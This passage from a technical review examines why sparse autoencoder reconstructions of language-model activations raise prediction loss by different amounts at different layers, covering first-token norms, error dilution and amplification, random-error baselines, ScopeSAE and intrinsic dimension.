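Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and equals the stream's dimension if the variance is spread evenly. It was 1.18 at layer 12 of the 410M model, which has a 1,024-dimensional stream. This implies that the top principal direction holds between 85 and 92 percent of the variance.

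This gives a rough estimate of how well the SAE reconstructs the variance outside the dominant direction. If all of its error lies there, the SAE fails to explain between 26 and 50 percent of that variance, although its overall FVU is only 3.9 percent. The same calculation gives 26 to 39 percent for the 70M model, where the participation ratio is 3.96, so the larger model no longer appears to have an advantage on this estimate.

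The evidence that the larger model also loses more prediction accuracy is much weaker. The intervals for the two scores overlap widely at $k = 8$. Ohagwu puts more weight on the 410M model having a higher $R^2$ and a lower score at all six values of $k$. But these six comparisons use the same two models and the same layers, with only one training run per SAE, so they are far from independent. The splice also comes at different relative depths, after two thirds of the blocks in the smaller model and just over half in the larger one.

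In a second set of SAEs, which included Pythia-160M, larger models again had higher $R^2$ and lower scores at $k = 8$ and $k = 16$. At $k = 32$ and $k = 64$, the score no longer fell steadily with size, and the intervals of all three models overlapped at every $k$.

Short training probably caused much of the difference in loss. After 10 million tokens at $k = 8$, only about one latent in eight ever activated on the evaluation text. The SAEs for the larger model had twice as many latents but no more training data. When Ohagwu retrained the middle-layer SAEs at $k = 32$ on 100 million tokens, the order reversed:

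| Training tokens, $k = 32$ | Score for Pythia-70M | Score for Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.731 | 0.714 |
| 100 million | 0.898 | 0.920 |

He also retrained the 70M model's SAE at $k = 8$ on 50 million tokens. Its score rose from 0.340 to 0.670, so the increase in loss halved, from 66 to 33 percent. $R^2$ rose only from 0.807 to 0.863. He didn't retrain the corresponding SAE for the 410M model, so the original comparison at $k = 8$ remains unresolved.

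Training the SAEs longer can't remove the difference in the denominator, because the variance of the activations is a property of the language model. That variance can also change abruptly between neighbouring layers. In Pythia-410M, the participation ratio falls from 112 at layer 4 to 2 at layer 5 and stays very low for many layers. The largest direction accounts for less than a tenth of the variance at layer 4 but at least 49 percent at layer 5. A plot of $R^2$ by layer could therefore improve suddenly at layer 5, even if the SAEs there were no better at reconstructing the rest of the stream.

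### Why first tokens score well but cause large losses

The longest vectors usually belong to the first token of a text. Gao and colleagues found that first-token norms in GPT-2 small are more than ten times those at other positions, except in the earliest layers and the final one. This ratio varies a lot between models. Gahtan and colleagues measured a peak ratio of 11 at layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B, compared with 310 in Llama 3.1 8B.

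First tokens are very easy to reconstruct with low normalised error. A first token can attend only to itself, so its vector depends only on the token's identity and position. If every text opens with the same marker, the vector is always the same. Even when the token varies, one large component dominates the vector, so a single latent can capture most of it. In the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, one of the most frequently active latents always has its large values at the first token, typically between 14.6 and 14.8.

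Despite this low error, splicing damages predictions at the first position much more than at others. The group attributes this to the large component mainly serving other tokens. Earlier research had found that these vectors absorb spare attention. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when there is no useful information for a head to move, it puts most of its weight on the first token. The first token's own prediction depends on the rest of its vector, which is tiny in comparison.

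Suppose the large component is ten times as long as the rest of the vector and at right angles to it. An SAE that reproduced the large component perfectly and missed everything else would have a normalised error of 1/101, or about 1 percent, but would lose all the information the model needs for the first token's prediction. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may subtract the large component at the final layer, where first-token norms return to normal. If it does, the SAE's error would then be as large as what remains.

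The pattern across layers supports this account. The normalised error and added loss at the first position are more typical in the very early layers and the final layer of GPT-2 small, where first-token norms are closer to normal. The group didn't test the explanation directly. They could have done so by, for example, splicing in only the large component.

Replacing the first token's activation can also harm later predictions by shifting attention throughout the text. If attention heads attend less to the first token, their default target, they must attend more to other tokens, whether or not the information from those tokens is useful.

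The first token's effect on a layer profile depends on the context length. If splicing in the autoencoder raised the loss at the first position by 1 nat, it would raise the average by 0.016 nats over 64-token contexts, which Gao and colleagues used, but by only 0.001 nats over 1,024-token contexts. The increase would occur mainly at layers where first-token norms are large, so a short context could change the profile's shape as well as its height.

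First tokens can distort other comparisons between layers too. Gahtan and colleagues measured how similar the residual stream is at different layers, using activations averaged over each text. By their summary measure, layers were more alike than a simple reference predicted in all of the 16 models except Gemma 3 12B. When they rescaled every token's activation to the same norm before averaging, Gemma 3 12B's layers were also more alike than predicted.

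Lieberum and colleagues leave special tokens out of the average loss, but altering the beginning-of-sequence token's activation still affects later tokens. For SAEs that were never trained on this token, the safest choice is to keep its original activation.

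## How an error at one layer reaches the output

SAEs with the same relative error can cause very different delta losses at different layers. The blocks after the splice receive the error along with the rest of the stream, and they can shrink or enlarge it before it reaches the predictions.

### The loss near the original activation

Write $\ell(x)$ for the loss as a function of the stream $x$ at the splice, and $\delta = \hat{x} - x$ for the reconstruction error. For small errors,

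$$\ell(x + \delta) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

The gradient $g$ is the slope of the loss in each direction, and the Hessian $H$ is the loss's curvature. The last two terms, averaged over tokens, give delta loss.

The gradient term can be positive or negative. An SAE has no access to the next token, so its error should help about as often as it hurts. If the model's probabilities matched the text exactly, the term would average to zero. To see this, write $g_v = -\nabla \log p(v)$ for the gradient when the next token is $v$. Then

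$$\sum_v p(v)\,g_v = -\nabla \sum_v p(v) = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. That leaves the curvature term. For such a model the average Hessian equals the Fisher information matrix $F$, so

$$\Delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\delta^\top F \delta] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v p(v)\,(g_v^\top \delta)^2\right]$$

An error therefore increases the loss if it changes the log-probabilities of likely tokens, and doubling the error quadruples the increase. The same expression approximates the KL divergence between the intact and spliced predictions, even when the model's probabilities don't match the text.

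Researchers who compress models use the same simplification for errors in the weights. *ActQuant* (2026), a paper on storing robot-control models in fewer than four bits per weight, drops the gradient term as negligible and estimates the Hessian from the Fisher matrix.

### Why variance is a poor guide to the loss

An SAE's training loss weights errors equally in every direction, but delta loss weights each direction by $F$. Suppose the stream has a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and $F$ is 0.002 along the first and 1 along the second. An SAE that fails to reconstruct a tenth of the variance along the first direction has an FVU of about 10 percent and adds 0.01 nats to the prediction loss. Losing all the variance along the second direction instead gives an FVU of only about 1 percent but adds 0.5 nats.

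A mathematical result by Delisle and Tan shows another way that variance can mislead. They consider an activation $a\mathbf{v}$ that varies only along one direction $\mathbf{v}$, and prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct it perfectly. Their construction uses two latents that lean to opposite sides of $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\mathbf{d}_\pm = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}$$

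The two latents' components along $\mathbf{u}$ cancel when both latents are active. If one drops out, the squared error is $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, and part of the error lies along $\mathbf{u}$, where the original activation had no component. When $\theta = 60^\circ$, the squared error is $a^2$, and three quarters of it lies outside $\mathbf{v}$. Failing to reconstruct a high-variance direction could therefore add error along a low-variance direction that later blocks depend on. The proof shows that such SAEs exist, but not that training produces them.

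### What the remaining blocks do to an error

If $f_l$ is everything block $l$ adds to the stream, an error $e_l$ changes as follows:

$$e_{l+1} = e_l + \big[f_l(x_l + e_l) - f_l(x_l)\big]$$

The first term is the existing error, which the residual stream carries forward unchanged. The bracketed term is the block's response to that error. If the response is zero, the error stays the same size while the stream grows, so the error shrinks relative to the stream. A response that adds to the error amplifies it, and a response in the opposite direction corrects it.

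#### Dilution

The final normalisation makes the error's size relative to the stream matter at the output. With dilution alone and GPT-2 XL's growth of 4.5 percent per block, a relative error of 10 percent made $n$ blocks before the end arrives as $10/1.045^n$ percent:

| Blocks left to run, of 48 | Relative error at the output | Cost relative to an error after the last block |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2.1% | 0.04 |
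| 24 | 3.5% | 0.12 |
| 12 | 5.9% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 8.4% | 0.70 |
| 0 | 10% | 1 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the added loss grows with the square of the error. On that assumption, the same relative error adds about 17 times as much loss 4 blocks before the end of the model as it does 36 blocks before the end.

#### Amplification

Blocks do respond to errors, though, starting with the normalisation of their input. For LayerNorm, without its learned scale, a small error passes through the matrix

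$$J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - \frac{(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top}{d\,\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the stream's $d$ entries. Dividing by $\sigma$ means that an error of fixed length has less effect on a longer stream. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out this attenuation but leaves open whether errors grow or shrink over many layers.

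The last term of the matrix removes the part of the error parallel to the residual-stream vector. An SAE can therefore get a vector's length slightly wrong with little effect on the model's predictions. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee rescaled each original activation to the length of its SAE reconstruction, and the KL divergence was almost zero.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changes in the residual stream's direction with changes in its length that start at the same size. By the final layer, the changes in direction had grown 24.8-fold and the changes in length 7.8-fold. Errors in length can grow because later blocks add their outputs to a stream of the wrong length, so the sum also points in the wrong direction.

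Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) analysed the parts of a transformer separately in *Chaos in reason* and found that attention and MLP layers expand errors, while normalisation and the residual connections counteract the expansion. The balance between these effects determines how much of an error reaches the output.

Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, measured this balance layer by layer. They added a small perturbation to the embeddings and tracked its squared relative error, $\|e\|^2/\|x\|^2$. The ratio of this quantity after a layer to its value before is

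$$\rho = \frac{\text{growth of the error's squared length}}{\text{growth of the stream's squared length}}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the relative error shrinks.

| Model | Layer transitions where the relative error shrinks | Largest $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11 of 11 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 23 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13 of 23 | 1.11 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 19 of 29 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 of 31 | 1.14 |
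| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 35 | 1.33 |

GPT-2 small is the only one of the six models in which the relative error always shrinks. Even there, dilution is not the only effect. The stream's squared length grows 123-fold across the first layer, so dilution alone would give a ratio of 1/123. The measured ratio was about 0.25, which means the error itself became about 5.5 times as long.

In Mistral-7B, the stream grows about 260-fold from start to finish, yet the relative error increases at 14 of the 31 transitions. The error must therefore grow at a similar rate to the stream through much of the network. *Echo* (2026), a paper on compressing the data that chips exchange while running a model, cites a similar finding that small perturbations grow with depth at the same rate as the stream. If that held exactly, a relative error of 10 percent at any layer would still be 10 percent at the output, and early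 layers would lose the advantage they have in the dilution table.

These ratios may explain why profiles differ between models. When the ratio is below 1 at every layer, errors of equal relative size raise the loss more at later layers, as in GPT-2 small. When ratios above 1 dominate, earlier errors raise it more. That might help explain why delta loss falls with depth through most of Qwen3-1.7B, since relative error grows at 17 of 35 transitions in the larger Qwen3-8B. But the 35 transitions together could still reduce the error, and the smaller model may behave differently.

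GPT-2 Medium would make a good test. Its last layer doubles the squared relative error because its attention output is unusually large. If an SAE just before that layer and one just after it have equal relative errors, the one before should cause more loss.

The ratios describe a perturbation that began at the embeddings and that earlier blocks have changed by the time it reaches layer 20. An SAE error introduced at layer 20 could behave differently. The measurements are also noisy. Basu and colleagues report that the largest ratio varied from 1.1 to 1.7 across runs.

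Damaging a block's weights produces another pattern across layers. When the group heavily compressed one layer of GPT-2 small at a time, compressing layer 0 raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, to over 1.5 million, while compressing any of layers 6 to 10 raised it only to between 26 and 29. Splicing, by contrast, causes the least loss near the embeddings, because it leaves the blocks intact and changes only their input. The loss from splicing therefore has to be measured at each layer and can't be inferred from that layer's sensitivity to compression.

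#### Correction

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports evidence that later layers also correct errors. After the experimenters added a vector to the stream, the cosine similarity between the altered and original streams moved back towards 1 over the following layers. The component of their difference along the added vector decayed exponentially.

The recovery in cosine similarity is weak evidence that later blocks correct the error, because dilution alone would produce the same recovery. A decaying projection is stronger evidence if it measures absolute length, since an error that later blocks only carried forward would keep its length. The paper also uses this recovery to explain why vectors added at late layers barely affect the output, but fewer blocks remain to correct a late error, so correction alone should make late errors more harmful.

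Correction may work only for errors below a certain size. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2 small's layer 6 activations steadily further from their original values. KL divergence typically stayed low at first, in a range they call a plateau, then rose roughly linearly. The quadratic formula can describe the start of such a curve but not the linear part, so it may overestimate the effect of large errors.

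The plateaus may also depend on the model itself having produced the activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations built from SAE latents lacked plateaus, even when their statistics resembled those of real activations. SAE reconstructions may lack them too, but these artificial activations were not reconstructions of the activations at particular tokens.

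### Does dilution explain the last layers of GPT-2 small?

In OpenAI's sweep and in Bloom's suite, SAEs near the end of GPT-2 small can cause more loss than earlier ones even when they reconstruct activations better. A simple explanation is dilution, because fewer blocks remain to shrink a late error.

Bloom's figures allow a rough test. If delta loss is proportional to the squared relative error at the output, dividing it by the unexplained variance shows how costly a given amount of error is at each layer. The table assumes an intact loss of 3.30:

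| Layer in Bloom's suite | Unexplained variance | Delta loss | Delta loss per percentage point unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.18 | 0.059 |
| 6 | 6.1% | 0.14 | 0.023 |
| 9 | 7.9% | 0.15 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 8.9% | 0.22 | 0.025 |
| 11 | 6.7% | 0.27 | 0.040 |

Dilution fits the results at the end of the network well. In Bloom's figures, the loss added per percentage point rises by a factor of 1.63 from layer 10 to layer 11, which are one block apart. Basu and colleagues found a ratio $\rho$ of about 0.65 for the last layers of GPT-2 small. At that ratio, running one more block would reduce the loss an error adds by a factor of 1/0.65, or 1.54, which is close to Bloom's 1.63.

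But dilution does not explain the middle layers. It should make the added loss per percentage point rise at every layer, but the added loss per point falls by about two thirds between layers 3 and 9. Perhaps the SAE at layer 3 makes errors in directions to which the model is unusually sensitive, or the blocks that follow amplify them. The variance figures are also unreliable in the middle of GPT-2 small, where a single direction can hold nearly all the variance. The close match at the end may therefore be partly luck.

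After the last block, there is nothing left to dilute or correct an error. It passes only through the final normalisation and the unembedding, which turn it into a change $\Delta z_v$ in the score of each token. The KL divergence is then approximately

$$D(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{v \sim p}(\Delta z_v)$$

Raising every score equally doesn't change the loss, but changing the scores of likely tokens by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.5, adds about 0.125 nats. Variance in the stream affects this formula only through the scores, so an SAE can have a low normalised MSE after the last block and still distort the score differences between the most likely tokens.

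### SAE errors compared with random errors

Comparing an SAE's error with a random error of the same length separates the size of the error from its direction. In a stream with $d$ dimensions, the quadratic formula gives an average cost for a random error of length $\varepsilon$ of

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F)}{d}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(F)/d$ is the sensitivity of an average direction. If an SAE's error costs three times as much, it lies in directions that are on average three times as sensitive.

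In Gurnee's comparison on GPT-2 small, SAE errors caused 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of random errors and about 2 to 4 times the increase in loss. The whole distribution of KL values was higher for SAE errors, so the difference was not due to a few extreme tokens.

He also tested whether the errors were worse because they compounded across tokens. He replaced only the 32nd token's activation in each text and measured the predictions at that position and the next 16. The SAE's error still caused more than twice the KL divergence of a random error at positions 32 and 33, except at position 33 when he spliced at layer 11. Only one block remains after that point, so the error can reach other tokens through only one attention layer.

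Gurnee suspected that his baseline, a random vector, might be too weak because it spreads over all 768 dimensions, including any that later blocks hardly use. If those blocks used only half the dimensions, all equally, and the SAE's error lay entirely in that half, it would cause twice as much prediction loss as a random error of the same size. For this to explain a ratio of 4.5, the blocks would have to use only about 170 dimensions.

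A commenter on the post proposed a related explanation, that later blocks may correct errors by reading the stream along particular feature directions and ignoring values below a threshold. A random vector is almost at right angles to each of these directions, so it changes every reading only slightly. An SAE's error may be concentrated on a few features and push their readings past the threshold. Gurnee replied that, if so, the SAE's error should nearly always be much worse than a random one. But in his earlier comparison with 500 random errors for several single tokens at layer 6, many SAE errors were about as harmful as a typical random error, and many others were far worse.

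#### Better baselines

Lee and Heimersheim used two baselines with random directions that resemble the variation in real activations. The first uses the difference between two random vectors drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The second uses the difference between two real activations from other text. Neither direction includes the activation being tested. Earlier baselines partly subtracted that activation, which does more damage than most other changes.

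A follow-up paper repeated Gurnee's comparison at every layer of GPT-2 small, using about 2 million tokens, and published the results as a plot. As in Gurnee's results, ordinary random errors caused much less KL divergence than the SAE's errors. The paper's new baselines were generally closer to the SAE, and at layer 6 the baseline with matched covariance had nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between the new baselines and the SAE varied considerably between layers, and the paper doesn't explain why.

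The large gap in Gurnee's results therefore comes mostly from the unrealistic baseline. GPT-2 small is more sensitive to changes along directions where its activations vary than along a typical random direction, and SAE errors tend to lie in those directions. Variance is some guide to a direction's importance, though it can be badly misleading for a single dominant direction.

A dominant direction in the residual stream might also explain some of the variation between layers. Where it holds most of the variance, most of a matched random error lies along it, so the baseline mainly tests sensitivity to that direction. Removing the direction from both the autoencoder error and the random error, then repeating the comparison, would show whether this matters.

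### ScopeSAE and reconstructions that lower the loss

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an SAE whose reconstructions improve a model's predictions and whose errors are nearly orthogonal to the gradient of the prediction. If both results hold up, an SAE might improve a model by removing noise from its residual stream.

ScopeSAE chooses the splice layer separately for each token. It scores each candidate layer by multiplying the stream there by the gradient of the next token's log-probability, then picks the layer with the highest score. A single SAE trains on the chosen activations from all layers. At evaluation, its reconstruction replaces each token's activation only at the layer chosen for that token. Because that layer varies by token, the resulting delta losses don't belong in an ordinary layer profile.

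| Model | Blocks | Candidate layers | Active latents | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 | 3 to 11 | 64 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 24 | 5 to 17 | 32 | −1.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 6 to 20 | 128 | −0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 7 to 23 | 128 | −0.12 |

Choosing the layer with the help of the true next token could leak the answer. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B with the model's own top prediction instead, and delta loss was still −0.21. Choosing layers in the same way but using ordinary SAEs gave +0.08, so the selection alone doesn't produce the gain.

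#### Larger changes to the predictions

ScopeSAE's delta loss is negative, but it changes the model's output distribution more than an ordinary TopK SAE does. Its KL divergence on Llama-3.2-1B is 495, compared with 109 for a TopK SAE at layer 11. These values are far too large to be nats per token. The code given for ScopeSAE's KL training loss divides by the number of sequences, not tokens. If the evaluation does the same with its 512-token contexts, the values are about 0.97 and 0.21 nats per token. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) also reports values in the hundreds, so the convention may come from earlier work.

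ScopeSAE changes the model's predictions about 4.5 times as much as an ordinary SAE does. When Zeng and colleagues trained its decoder further to match the original predictions, KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, but delta loss rose from −0.20 to +0.07, so the improvement in loss disappeared.

Delta loss can be negative only if the intact model predicts the text imperfectly. That is likely here, since all four models are instruction-tuned and the evaluation text is ordinary web pages.

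The intact loss of Llama-3.2-1B also looks suspicious. The reconstruction's loss is 3.78, which puts the intact loss at about 3.98. Reconstruction lowers the loss by 0.44 on tokens that the intact model already predicts correctly and raises it by 0.14 on the others. For these changes to average −0.20, the intact model's top prediction must be right on about 59 percent of tokens. The other 41 percent would then need an average loss of roughly 8 to 9 nats to bring the overall loss to 3.98, while guessing evenly among Llama's tokens would give 11.8. Padding or special tokens in the average might explain such high losses, or the two results might come from different samples.

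The gain on Qwen2.5-0.5B is even harder to accept at face value. A delta loss of −1.15 would mean that replacing the model's activations with a lossy copy more than triples the geometric mean probability of the correct token.

A simpler explanation for the gains is that the reconstruction makes the model more confident. This would lower the loss where the top prediction is right and raise it where it is wrong, as in the results for Llama-3.2-1B. Multiplying all the intact model's scores by one well-chosen constant also makes it more confident, so researchers could test how much of the gain this produces without an SAE.

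#### What orthogonality to the gradient means

Zeng and colleagues attribute the gain to removing information irrelevant to the prediction. The mean absolute cosine similarity between ScopeSAE's error and the gradient is 0.0103, below the 0.0176 expected for random vectors. Adding the orthogonal part of the error back to the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.33, while adding the parallel part lowers it by 0.11.

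The gradient is one direction in a stream of 2,048 dimensions, so almost any error is nearly orthogonal to it. When the cosine similarity between the error and the gradient is about 0.01, the orthogonal part contains roughly 99.99 percent of the error's squared length. Adding that part back nearly restores the original activation, which had a higher loss than the reconstruction. The test therefore does little to show which part of the error matters. Using a subspace of up to four gradient directions gave similar results, but this still leaves at least 2,044 dimensions in the "irrelevant" part.

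An orthogonal error can still be harmful, because orthogonality removes only the gradient term for one token's own prediction. The curvature term and any effect on later tokens remain, and the increase of 0.33 shows how large these can be. The chance level of 0.0176 also assumes random vectors with no preferred directions, the same assumption that made SAE errors in GPT-2 look unusually harmful. Random errors with the covariance of real activations would be a fairer comparison.

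#### A profile from the control experiment

The most useful result for comparing layers comes from one of the paper's controls. Zeng and colleagues trained an ordinary TopK SAE at each layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and evaluated each one at its own layer:

| Layer | Delta loss | Layer | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 8 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.099 | 9 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 10 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 11 | 0.114 |
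| 4 | 0.076 | 12 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 13 | 0.176 |
| 6 | 0.096 | 14 | 0.175 |
| 7 | 0.104 | 15 | 0.389 |

The SAEs have 16,384 latents and were trained on about 100 million tokens. Delta loss rises gradually from layer 3 and more than doubles between layers 14 and 15. The shape is much closer to OpenAI's profile of GPT-2 small than to the profile of Qwen3-1.7B, which keeps falling to the last layer. Each layer has only one SAE, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance, but the jump at the last layer is far larger. The absolute values should be read with some caution because the intact model's loss is odd, though every layer is measured against that same baseline.

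If the numbering refers to block outputs, an error at layer 15 goes straight to the final normalisation. Assuming equal relative errors at layers 14 and 15, dilution alone would explain the jump only if the last block increased the stream's norm to about 1.5 times its previous value. The paper doesn't report reconstruction errors or residual norms for these SAEs, so the last layer may instead be harder to reconstruct.

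## Why activations at some depths are harder to reconstruct

Reconstruction error changes with depth even among SAEs with the same width and L0. Deeper activations may contain more features or spread over more dimensions, while activations in the last layers may be easier to reconstruct because they mainly encode the next token. A fixed width or amount of training may suit some layers better than others. None of these explanations fits every model, because the hardest layers differ between models.

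### Where the error is highest

In GPT-2 small, reconstruction gets worse through most of the network and improves in the last two layers. Qwen3-1.7B shows almost the reverse. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) measured its FVU on a set of logical reasoning questions and found 0.07 to 0.18 at layers 2 to 7, compared with about 0.01 to 0.03 at layers 20 to 24. He, Wang and colleagues found a marked rise in delta loss at layers 2 to 4. Poor reconstruction may explain part of that rise, although their SAEs explained a substantial share of the variance at every depth.

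In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, a study of how long latents stay active in a text, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) found that SAEs reconstructed more than 0.7 of the activations' squared norm at every layer of five models, and more than 0.8 at most layers. The share was lowest in Llama-3-8B and the second half of Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Hardest layers | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Shortly before the end, with an improvement in the last two layers | Normalised MSE (Gao and colleagues); variance explained (Bloom) |
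| Qwen3-1.7B | Layers 2 to 7 of 28 | FVU on reasoning questions |
| Qwen3-8B | Second half | Share of squared norm reconstructed, without extreme tokens |

The two Qwen models may differ less than they appear to in the table. Cagnetta and Acevedo left out tokens whose squared norm was more than 20 times the layer's median. At layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, these few tokens accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error, so including them would have made the results for the first half much worse. The SAEs came from Qwen-Scope, which excluded activations with extreme norms from its training data, so it is unsurprising that they reconstruct such tokens poorly. If the Qwen3-1.7B measurement included similar tokens, they could account for some of its early peak.

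### More features as context accumulates

Near the embeddings, a token's residual stream contains little more than the token's identity and position. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens. If this increases the number of active features, a fixed number of latents will capture a smaller share of them.

For example, suppose an activation consists of $m$ equally strong features at right angles to one another, and each of an SAE's $k$ active latents captures one. Then

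$$\mathrm{FVU} = 1 - \frac{k}{m}$$

A small increase in the number of features could more than double the error. With 32 active latents, the error is 9 percent if there are 35 features and 20 percent if there are 40.

If this explanation is right, tokens later in a text should also be harder to reconstruct, because more context precedes them. Gao and colleagues found that they are, and suggest that the residual stream has more features at later positions.

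Lieberum and colleagues found the same pattern with SAEs of 131,000 latents at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. Residual-stream error rises quickly from near zero over the first few tokens, then more slowly. These JumpReLU SAEs can activate more latents on harder tokens, so a fixed limit on active latents can't be the whole reason for the increase.

Error changes with token position differently for attention and MLP outputs. For attention outputs, it rises until about the hundredth token and then stays nearly flat. For MLP outputs, it peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly. The group speculates that attention tracks long-range dependencies, while MLPs do more local work, such as recognising short sequences of tokens. This fits the idea that context makes activations more complex, since attention is the part of the model that gathers context.

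The position results are weaker evidence about depth. Lieberum and colleagues report qualitatively similar curves at other layers, but if the explanation is right, error should hardly depend on position at the embeddings and should depend on it more as attention layers add context. Measuring how much error increases with position at each layer would test this directly.

Deeper layers appear to carry more information from one token to the next. Cagnetta and Acevedo counted how many consecutive tokens each latent stays active for. Among the 1,000 most active latents at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average rose from 1.1 tokens at layer 0 to 1.8 in deeper layers. When they shuffled the tokens within each text, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 at every layer, so most of the increase comes from the order of the text. In all five models, most of the growth happened in the first half of the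 network.

Even if latents stay active across more tokens, each token doesn't necessarily have more features, because information about the context could replace information about the token itself. In Gemma 2 2B, the average activation frequency of the selected latents stayed between 3 and 7 percent and did not increase with depth. This doesn't settle whether the number of features per token grows with depth, because SAE training limits how many latents are active, however many features the model has.

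More direct evidence comes from Gemma Scope 2's multi-layer models, in which deeper layers had a larger share of the active latents. This pattern matches the rise and late fall of reconstruction error in GPT-2 small, but not its early peak in Qwen3-1.7B.

### More dimensions in the middle

A second explanation is the activations' intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. This can be far smaller than the number of entries in the activation vector, just as a curved sheet of paper is two-dimensional although it sits in three-dimensional space.

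*Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) estimates it with a method called TwoNN. For each activation, the method divides the distance to the second-nearest other activation by the distance to the nearest. If $\mu$ is this ratio and $r$ the intrinsic dimension, the share of activations with a ratio below $\mu$ should be

$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-r}$$

The median ratio is therefore $2^{1/r}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in 20. The two distances become more similar as the number of dimensions increases.

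In the models that paper tested, intrinsic dimension rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle or deeper layers, and declines gradually near the output. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) also found a peak in the intermediate layers. The peak was much smaller on random text and absent in untrained models, so it seems to come from learned processing of language. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) put the peak at about 19 to 22 dimensions in all six models it tested, including GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions.

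The peak can also come before the middle of the network. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), a study of protein and image models, describes one that develops in roughly the first third.

If intrinsic dimension determined reconstruction error, both should peak at the same depth. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) found such a link in the image model ResNet-50. It compressed activations from the model's layers into 32 numbers and reconstructed them. The correlation between the reconstructions and the originals was 0.514 at the first layer, 0.586 at the last, and clearly lower in between. The paper attributes the dip to the higher intrinsic dimension of the middle layers, whose variance doesn't fit into 32 dimensions.

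That result may not carry over to SAEs. The image experiment used the same 32 dimensions for every activation, whereas an SAE's active latents come from tens of thousands of directions and can differ for each token. An SAE with 32 active latents also has more than the 20 or so that intrinsic dimension alone would seem to require. But 32 may still be too few, because a curved surface can bend through many more directions than it has dimensions, and the SAE has to approximate it using fixed directions.

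A measure of how many directions the activations use overall gives a very different picture. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, calculated the effective rank of activations in several language models:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

where $\sigma_k$ measures how widely the activations spread along the $k$-th principal direction. The effective rank equals the full dimension of the stream if the spread is the same in every direction.

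The effective rank of the residual stream was around 90 percent of the maximum. At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues had to keep 96.9 percent of the dimensions, or about 3,970 of 4,096, to recover 99 percent of the loss caused by zeroing the stream. The participation ratios near 1 in Pythia-410M are compatible with this because effective rank gives dominant directions less weight than the participation ratio does, and because Wang and colleagues excluded activations with extreme norms.

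The effective rank is already so high that it can rise only a little further at the layers that are hardest to reconstruct. Intrinsic dimension could still plausibly explain an error peak in the middle layers, but testing this would require measuring both intrinsic dimension and SAE error at every layer of the same language model.

### Specialisation near the output

The last blocks can discard information that only earlier blocks used, since only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after them. If less information remains, activations in these layers should be easier to reconstruct. This could explain the improvement in the late layers of GPT-2 small.

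Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also trained SAEs on what each attention and MLP layer adds to the residual stream. The SAEs' error peaked around layer 6, and for attention outputs it fell sharply at the final layer. The last attention layer may therefore add something simpler than earlier ones do.

First-token norms probably don't cause the improvement. They return to normal at the final layer, which makes first tokens harder to reconstruct there.

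Vision models are a useful comparison because they don't predict a next token. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained SAEs on DINOv3, a vision transformer, and found that later layers were harder to reconstruct at a given sparsity. The paper contrasts this with the improvement in GPT-2's last two layers and cites next-token prediction as the difference between the models. But it measured raw squared error, which also rises when activations have larger norms. A comparison using fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) would be more convincing.

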